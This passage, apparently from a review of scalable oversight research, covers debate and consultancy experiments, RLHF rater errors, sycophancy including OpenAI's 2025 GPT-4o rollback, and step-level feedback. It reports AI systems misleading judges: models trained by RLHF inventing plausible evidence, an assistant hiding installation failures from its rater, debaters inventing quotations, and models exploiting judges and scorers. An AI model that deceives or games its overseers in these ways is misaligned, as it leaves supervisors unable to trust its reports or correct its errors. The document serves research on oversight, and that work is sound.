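The first two debate experiments with QuALITY stories found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for right and wrong answers, with supporting quotations. They earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could consult the whole story.

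Judges who saw only the story were right 63 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for those who also saw the quotations and 68 to 72 per cent for those who saw both the quotations and the arguments. Each range reflects the different ways the researchers chose the wrong answer. The quotations therefore helped the judges, but adding arguments brought no further improvement. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

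Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added a round of counter-arguments. They also picked the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. The judges, who could decline to answer if unsure, were right 75 per cent of the time without arguments and 72 per cent with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Stronger incentives to abstain did not make the arguments useful either.

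*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, from 2023, reported the first clear gain. Nineteen people took part in 413 sessions, some as both debaters and judges, and most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. The judges never saw the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. With human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies and revealed, on average, only 3.5 per cent of the story.

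Judges who met a human consultant arguing for the wrong answer accepted that answer 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In a debate, an opponent solves this problem by quoting the passage. When judges made mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence in 46 per cent of cases and the judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38 per cent, so knowing nothing about the story was not the judge's only weakness.

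Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in its debates and 80 per cent in its consultancies. GPT-4 chose poor quotations, repeated them, and was bad at lying. In consultancy, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

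Khan and colleagues succeeded with AI debaters the following year, using GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the same model. Each time a debater spoke, the system drafted 16 arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The researchers selected the 21 human judges for how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. They deliberately did not use correct answers to select them, since nobody would have those when supervising a superhuman system. Without help, judges who had not read the story were right 60 per cent of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78 per cent and debate to 88 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that an earlier study had found for people who had read the story.

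In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. But when the judge heard from a single consultant instead, accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. The debate result is promising, since training would reward debaters for persuading the judge. However, the models had already been through RLHF, which tends to make them honest, so the pattern might not hold for a model that had learned to deceive people.

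| Study | Judges and debaters | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People judging people | Full, 90 seconds | 72–74%, with quotations | – | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People judging people | Full, five minutes | 75%, with quotations | – | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People judging people | Quotations only | – | 74% | 84% |
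| Michael and colleagues | People judging GPT-4 | Quotations only | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People judging GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 60%, without quotations | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models judging GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 48%, without quotations | 54% | 76% |

The studies' results differ partly because they compared debate with different baselines. A judge who can search the story and see well-chosen quotations is hard to improve on, whereas one who has seen nothing is close to guessing, and a consultant who is wrong half the time gives little guidance. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested a stronger baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser for each answer but the advisers never respond to each other. On hard questions, judges were right 57 per cent of the time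 with a single consultant, 62 per cent with two and 66 per cent with debate. More than half of debate's lead over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, and the rest from the exchange between them.

### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but less ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones, so no people took part.

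Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, a small model called Gemma 7B. Every judge did better still when it could read the article itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, one of the two mid-strength judges gained a little from debate and the other showed no clear gain. Gemma did worse with debate than without it, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to make much use of the arguments, and that the debaters had no advantage over Gemini.

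The experiments also tested models that defended the answer they believed, as they would in normal use. A single consultant then convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on the judge's approval could reinforce its mistakes. When the model faced an opponent, judges accepted somewhat fewer of the right answers but noticed many more of the wrong ones. Noticing wrong answers may matter more for training than overall accuracy. A judge who blindly trusts a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will be 90 per cent accurate, which is better than the judges in most of these experiments, but will never correct the model.

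The weak results on tasks of skill may have other causes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges did poorly because developers train models much more on answering questions than on judging debates. Human judges may also differ from model judges. Later studies found gains from debate when no information was hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people's accuracy on scientific topics rose from 41 to 58 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found improvements on code and logic for three of five pairs of models.

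*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) widened the gap in skill between the debaters and the judge. It trained debaters on mathematics problems and weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words. An extra round of debate helped this judge more than it helped the full-strength one. But the weakened judge was still less reliable overall, and one debater often persuaded it by inventing quotations from its opponent instead of finding errors in the mathematics. Together with Gemma's results, this fits Irving and Askell's guess that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate helps.

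### A missing text and a missing skill

The clearest gains from debate therefore come from experiments in which the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this models only one kind of advantage a system can have over its supervisor. Their judges could understand the story but had not seen it. Most could have answered the question after reading it, and a single well-chosen quotation could supply much of what they were missing.

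An expert's advantage is often understanding rather than access to information. Someone with no engineering training can read every word of page 140 and still not know whether the figures are alarming. The debaters can explain the figures, but the judge must still decide whose explanation to believe, and can't settle that by checking quotations. Kenton and colleagues make a similar objection. They expect superhuman systems to surpass people in mathematical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in access to information, and they want experiments to reproduce those gaps.

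The hidden-text experiments also gave judges a reliable source of facts, because the software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not find out. Some fields have comparable sources, such as experimental data in physics or a simulator in engineering. But a strong model may also rely on knowledge that it absorbed in training and cannot trace to any source, like the experienced engineer who feels that a pier is too slender.

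The stories also make the judge's job easier because they are fiction, so judges begin with no opinion about the answer. In 91 per cent of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began between 45 and 55 per cent confident in either side, but few real supervisors start out so neutral.

A hidden text is still a good model of one real obstacle, lack of time. A supervisor who cannot read every bridge report mostly needs someone to show them the right page, and the story experiments are good evidence that debaters can do this even when one of them is trying to mislead. The experiments support debate as a way to save a competent person's reading time, but they offer much less support for the claim that someone can judge work they would not understand even with unlimited time.

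In amplification, the most important thing for the human to know is which questions to ask. None of the debate experiments measures this, because the debaters chose the points in dispute, so the judges didn't have to. Bowman's participants had to work out their own questions and did well, but they could see the answer options and learned from the answer key as they went. Someone who starts with only the question "Does this report support the design?" needs to know enough about bridges to think of asking about the wind and the ground.

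### Questions whose answers arrive later

Sandwiching works only while some experts are ahead of the model. Once the model overtakes them, they can no longer say for certain whether the novices judged it correctly. A more decisive test would have non-experts supervise a system that is beyond expert level, on questions nobody can answer yet but whose answers will be known later. These could be about the result of an experiment that has not been run, a mathematical claim that a proof may soon settle, or how far a new bridge will bend in its load test.

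Participants would record their verdicts before the correct answers were known. One group would see only the system's answer, as raters do. Another would judge a debate about it, and a third would split the question into parts and put those to AI assistants. If RLHF's assumption about people is right, the first group should reject most of the system's mistakes. If only the debate judges can do so, people need an opponent to point out the flaws but can assess those flaws without being experts. If the third group does well, people who know little about a subject can still divide it up usefully. If experts succeed with the same help and novices fail, the supervisor needs to know the subject whichever method is used.

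The results would need to beat a simple rule of always accepting the system's answer, the comparison that *Confirmation bias* recommends. That rule is hard to beat when the system is nearly always right. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 questions, and the test needs to measure how well people catch them. The system should also have an incentive to defend its mistakes, ideally from training that rewards it for winning approval, since people may catch an honest model's errors more easily than those of a model that has learned to hide them.

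Participants in the 2022 experiment learned the right answers along the way. A test should avoid this, because Bowman and colleagues ultimately want methods that work on the first attempt, without experts to correct them. This kind of test would cover only questions whose answers later become known, which leaves out value judgements such as the choice between two transit systems.

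## What happens when the human is wrong

Even a supervisor who knows enough to judge a system's work will make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how the method uses the supervisor's judgments. RLHF averages many judgments, while amplification builds answers on earlier answers. In debate, a debater can look for claims that the judge is likely to get wrong.

### The cost of an error in each method

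Suppose raters in RLHF compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of picking the wrong one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model that best fits their choices scores the wrong answer higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

More data does not shrink this gap. If the choices are independent, 100 comparisons put it between 0 and 0.8, and 10,000 put it between 0.37 and 0.45, so the developer becomes surer of the wrong ranking. Taking the majority vote of five such raters raises the gap to 0.77, because the majority picks the wrong answer 68 per cent of the time.

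A gap of 0.41 can change the trained model a lot. If training works perfectly, the gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour. A model that starts out giving each answer half the time ends up giving the wrong, higher-scoring answer 60 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 98 per cent if β is 0.1.

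In amplification, suppose an answer depends on 100 steps and the person gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them later, the chance that every step is right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If three people did each step and the majority answer counted, the chance would rise to 97 per cent, for three times the work. This works only if the three make mistakes independently. If they all believe that the loads on page 140 already include a safety margin, they will all approve the overloaded pier. The model will then train on their answer and repeat the mistake as an assistant in the next round.

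In debate, suppose the judge misjudges 1 per cent of claims. A dishonest debater can choose which of 300 claims to rest its case on, and can predict the judge's verdicts. If the judge's errors fall independently across the claims, the chance that at least one of the 300 will fool the judge is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The same judge would be wrong about only one in a hundred claims picked at random. A judge who misjudged 0.1 per cent of claims would cut the debater's chance to 26 per cent, but choosing among 3,000 claims would bring it back to 95 per cent. These figures are pessimistic in that they ignore the opponent, who may be able to talk the judge out of the mistake.

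### Raters who prefer agreement

The best-studied systematic error in feedback is a preference for sycophantic answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 per cent of the time. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27 per cent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

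To test whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's rating data on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each response was. They fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. A single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer a response by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised the chance. A shift from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, so the bias is small in any one comparison, but training can amplify it, as in the first calculation.

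Raters also had trouble when the reply that agreed with the user was false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that explained the user's mistake and one that agreed with it convincingly. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a helpful correction 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their errors, and they probably could not tell which reply was right.

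A larger study has since narrowed this finding. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. They graded 41,783 examples from three sets of human ratings on how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries designed to study differences in values.

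The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When the user was wrong, results differed between the datasets. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and their instructions therefore seem to matter a lot, and developers can change both. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even from data in which raters rightly reward agreement, a model could learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

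They also found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. When they trained a small model with an AI judge, scoring guides that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about three points more inappropriate agreement than guides that played them down. Replacing raters with written criteria therefore does not remove sycophancy if the criteria favour agreement.

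### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, ratings from ordinary users helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

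The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report an experiment that separates the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI also failed to catch the problem before release. The automated tests looked good but didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The users who tested the model probably shared the bias that had shaped it, so their approval was weak evidence that it was good. Similarly, in experiments cited by *A Rational Analysis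 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, and in one case also thought the sycophantic models were less biased.

### Whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot

Besides reinforcing a preference for agreement, training could teach a model to make its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long texts and with programming problems. People judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each text question and ten for each program.

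After training, people approved the model's answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On the text questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent, or from 47 to 70 per cent with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena ratings. On the programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones still passed the few simple tests that people wrote.

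These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still consider the danger plausible, especially for future models. The 24-point rise is therefore not a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The figures from before training are more informative, because the criticism concerns the training itself. At that stage, people given three minutes accepted more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers.

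### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons well can also reward the wrong behaviour because they cannot see some of the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. If the installation fails, an error message appears unless the assistant has added an instruction to suppress such messages. When no message appears, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

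Suppose the rater values a failed installation at −5 and an untouched computer at 0. A visible error message then scores −5. If the rater thinks a silent log has a 20 per cent chance of hiding a failure, the silent log scores 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The assistant therefore gains four points each time it hides a failure, even though the rater knows that failures can be hidden and does the arithmetic correctly.

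Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system earns approval by making the rater overestimate its work. A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the system wastes effort on proving that it did well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, then any worse behaviour that RLHF favours over the best one shows at least one of these faults.

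The problem remains even with unlimited ratings. The rater's choices depend only on how good the system's behaviour looks, so the reward model learns to predict that instead of how good the behaviour is. A developer who knew exactly what the rater could see and believed could try to correct for this. Lang and colleagues did so in four simple simulations, and the system then learned the best behaviour in three of them. In some cases no correction is possible. For example, a successful software installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing error messages, so the ratings contain no information about which of the two the person would prefer.

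No people took part in these simulations. The theory assumes that raters choose sensibly given what they believe, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. They suggest combining many cheap ratings of partial evidence with a few expensive ratings of the full record, or letting raters question the system about what they cannot see. Debate might also help, because an opponent who has seen the full record can tell the judge about the hidden error. This works only if the opponent knows about the error and the judge can confirm it.

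### Whether the ratings are human

All these studies assume that the rater is a person trying to judge well. Some of OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for using AI, and one told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. According to internal documents, reviewers are supposed to look for patterns such as repeated words and very fast completion, but may not use AI detection software because it is considered unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response.

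A few raters who deliberately choose badly do limited damage when everyone's choices are averaged. If raters pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, the gap between the two answers' rewards is 1.39. If 5 per cent of them always pick the answer they think is worse, the gap falls to 1.21, and the better answer still has the higher reward. Raters who consult a chatbot cause a different problem, because many of them may use the same one. Their errors are then no longer independent, and a hundred raters may provide little more information than the chatbot would alone.

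The contractors' accounts do not show how common this is. The best measurements come from academic research, where studies also pay people online for their answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched 712,930 pieces of submitted work to the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who worked on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of the submissions, and this share had not risen in more than three years. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT for this work at least once, the top 5 per cent accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

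This rate is much lower than the contractors' accounts suggest, but rating for AI companies is different work. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and writing critiques of chatbot replies may well be both. They also could not detect the use of other chatbots. The rate varies greatly between sites. In a survey of 250 people, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found that the share of participants giving AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

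Existing checks would not catch much of this AI use. Researchers paid for 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted work that Sehgal and colleagues identified, including all 60 cases in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Prolific's detector examines only free text, but about half of the assisted work involved choices, ratings or exact answers. A detector like this would also miss AI use when a rater chooses between two responses. But a small group of workers does most of the assisted work, so removing the 5 per cent who did the most would have cut its rate from 1 to 0.4 per cent. An AI company that tracks its raters over many tasks could try to do the same.

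### Debate when the judge begins with a wrong belief

Giving honest raters more time may not correct a belief they already hold. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and an invented language, and then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Suggestions from the model about what to look up made no overall difference.

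Debate might do better, because one side has a reason to find the evidence against the judge's belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They answered first on their own, then again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

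Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Sceptical and mainstream judges gained about equally from debate. Consultancy harmed mainstream judges most, lowering their accuracy by more than seven points. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued against it. Most of debate's advantage among mainstream judges came from preventing such losses. They went from right to wrong in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of consultancies.

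Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves in 62 per cent of debates when they had been unsure, but in only 33 per cent when they had been at least 70 per cent confident. For the confident judges, consultancy did slightly better than debate, though the difference could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence, saw a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Some then discussed the question in a group. Each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier debates, as Rahman's participants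 might have.

| Condition | Accuracy before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
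| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the gains from ordinary debate and the two kinds of voting were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates its effect. That group started at 41 per cent, while the other four experimental groups started between 50 and 52 per cent, so some of the rise may just be a return to the average. With about 100 people in each group, the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points, a range that includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The discussion group gained 11 points before anyone had discussed anything, which also suggests that the debate gain is overstated, but the 11-point gain was not statistically significant.

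Judges in the pooled debate data were more accurate when they were confident. Overall, 61 per cent of their answers were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with at least 85 per cent confidence, but only about a quarter of answers were that confident. A developer could train on the confident verdicts alone, but would discard most of the judges' work. One in four of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong, and those errors might well be biased in one direction.

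The results for AI judges were mixed. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. When Carro and colleagues gave some models a false belief in their instructions, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 even less accurate but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate. One likely reason for the small gains is that the stronger models already knew most of the facts. In Rahman's study, AI judges with assigned personalities and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, which was better than the human judges.

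Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were simple. The difficulty came from unfamiliar facts rather than long reasoning, and no outside experts had checked the statements. The debaters also defended assigned statements and did not know what the judge believed. Both experiments therefore measure how often judges fail in an ordinary debate, but not how often they would fail against a debater that had trained on their verdicts and learned where they go wrong.

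### Judge hacking and juries

*Judge hacking* means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors, and the debate calculation above is a simple example. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of varied people might reduce the risk. In experiments, models trained by debating have already exploited an AI judge.

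A jury can help because a claim has to fool most of its members. Suppose again that each person misjudges 1 per cent of claims and a debater can choose among 300. If the jurors' errors are independent, the chance of finding a claim that fools a majority falls from 95 per cent with one judge to 9 per cent with three and 0.3 per cent with five. But suppose that 0.1 per cent of claims fool everybody, because they exploit a mistake that nearly all people make. The debater then has a 26 per cent chance of finding one of those, however large the jury is. Once only shared errors like these remain, the jury has to become more varied, because adding similar jurors no longer helps.

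The voting results fit this argument loosely. If jurors are right 61 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority of three should be right about 67 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues' majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time, which could mean that the judges shared some errors, though the sample is too small to be sure. The votes were formed afterwards by combining individual answers, not by convening juries.

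Discussion is riskier than voting because judges can persuade each other of something false. Discussion among people left accuracy almost unchanged. In panels of seven copies of the same AI model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 per cent of the time and a wrong one 9 per cent of the time. When the panel contained different models with different assigned backgrounds, they gave up a right answer 11 per cent of the time and a wrong one 28 per cent of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The experiment varied the models and the backgrounds together, so it is unclear which helped. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

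A jury also cannot help with every weakness in human supervision. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) names five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and vary with context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much material, they have a limited ability to reason about counterfactuals, and they struggle to verify work beyond their expertise. Juries mainly remedy bias, and even then they may fail if everyone has the same bias. Psychologists have documented many widespread biases. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), a workshop proposal by several of the same researchers, mentions that an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, that an arbitrary number can skew their estimates, and that they often stop searching once they find something good enough.

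When jurors' values differ, the majority outvotes the rest, so the choice of jurors decides whose values count. A jury also makes the shortage of attention worse, because five people have to read the same material. More jurors are not necessarily better at working out what would have happened under other circumstances (counterfactual reasoning), such as whether the assistant would have reported an error if it had known that nobody could see the log. If none of the jurors can read a table of loads, their agreement that a bridge is safe is weak evidence.

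### Correcting errors faster than training exploits them

People can correct many of these errors once they know about them. A developer can rewrite a rater's instructions, add a missing criterion to a rubric or show a judge a trick that has fooled others. But training can then find another error, so the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than training finds them. None of the experiments described here measures both rates. Rahman's and Carro's judges faced debaters that had not been trained against them. Wen's team did train a model against human judgement, but the training was faulty.

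An experiment could measure the effects of training on human verdicts and of correcting the judges' mistakes by alternating between the two. Researchers would plant faults in documents such as engineering reports, so that they knew the right answers and the judges did not. A system would train on the judges' verdicts for a fixed period. New judges would then assess its work, and the researchers would record how often they approved a wrong answer. A separate team without access to the answers would then look for the judges' mistakes and make one change to the judging process, such as a new instruction, a different debate rule or a more varied group of judges. The cycle would then repeat.

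If wrong approvals became rarer over the cycles and each repair lasted longer than the last, people would be correcting errors faster than training could exploit them. People would be falling behind if wrong approvals returned to their old level after every repair, or returned sooner each time. Running the same cycles with raters, single debate judges and juries would show whether debate slows exploitation or speeds it up by giving a debater more claims to choose from. For amplification, experimenters would count how many errors planted in single steps reach the final answer.

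At least the measurements would need human judges, because an AI judge may have different weaknesses. Detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 10 to 5 per cent takes about 430 wrong answers for each measurement. At 11 minutes per answer, the average in Rahman's study, that is about 80 hours of judging, which is feasible. Training on human verdicts would take far more, so most of the training would probably have to use a model of the judges, updated after each repair.

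The separate team should not see the answers, because developers will not have them either. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days because the behaviour was visible as soon as people used it. But if every reviewer misses an overloaded pier in a bridge design, the mistake will not show until the bridge is carrying traffic.

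## Whether the human shapes the model's reasoning or only judges it

Better instructions and more varied juries change how people judge a model's work, but people still see the work only after it is finished. A person can also get involved while the model is still reasoning. They might then catch a mistake before later steps depend on it, though the model also gets more chances to influence them.

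### Four levels of involvement

| What the person does | With the bridge report | Where this is usual |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a finished answer | Approves or rejects the one-page summary | RLHF, and debate in its original form |
| Scores each step | Marks the first wrong sentence in the model's reasoning | Feedback on mathematical solutions |
| Asks questions while the model argues | Asks whether the listed loads include a safety margin | Consultancy, and some forms of debate |
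| Chooses the subquestions | Asks for the load and capacity of each pier | Amplification |

Scores affect the model only through training, so they can improve later answers but not the one the person is scoring. A question or subquestion from the person can change the current answer. Irving and colleagues have the judge wait until the debaters finish, so the judge influences the arguments only through the debaters' expectations about what will win.

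Each method can give the human a more active or more passive role. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debates that a person moderates. OpenAI's work on summarising books used a version of amplification in which a program divided the text, so people did ordinary rating. RLHF can also use ratings of single reasoning steps.

### Feedback on each step

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If it rejects a flawed bridge design only because it misread the date on a soil survey, a rater who sees only the verdict rewards the misreading too.

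*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and grade-school maths problems. For step feedback, people saw a problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning that the step was false or that the model could no longer reach the right answer without undoing it. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly from people who often disagreed with others, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

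A reward model learned to predict these labels. The language model then generated 96 candidates for each step, and the reward model picked the best one, until the solution was complete. The language model was then trained on these solutions. With final-answer feedback, it instead generated whole solutions and was trained on those that reached the right number.

The two kinds of feedback produced similar numbers of wrong answers but very different rates of faulty reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4 per cent contained a faulty step when the model had learned from final answers, compared with 3.8 per cent when it had learned from human-written solutions and step labels. These figures are uncertain because the people who checked the reasoning often disagreed, even on grade-school maths. The figures fall to 2.1 and 0.5 per cent if both checkers must call a step faulty, and rise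 to 22.8 and 7.1 per cent if one is enough.

People may not have to mark many steps to get most of this benefit. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right. To their surprise, its scores agreed more with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Training a language model against those scores reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5 per cent. The researchers warn that this may be specific to these problems.

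A larger comparison in 2023 used harder problems and 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Step feedback clearly beat final-answer feedback, and the best model solved 78 per cent of a representative sample of the problems. Each label also helped more when the researchers chose which solutions people marked instead of picking them at random.

Developers have since looked for ways to label steps without people. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that generates the labels automatically or uses formal verification tools to train the step scorer. It adds that when a model acts as an agent, for example by using software, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, so researchers estimate this from the outcome of the task. This brings back part of the original problem, since a bad step that happens to precede a good result may get a high score. Step scorers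 also have trouble with unfamiliar material. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), they typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets, where a language model asked to criticise each step does better.

### Rewarding the reasoning that people can see

A step scorer is itself a trained model with flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the scorer's ratings can learn to exploit those flaws without reasoning any better.

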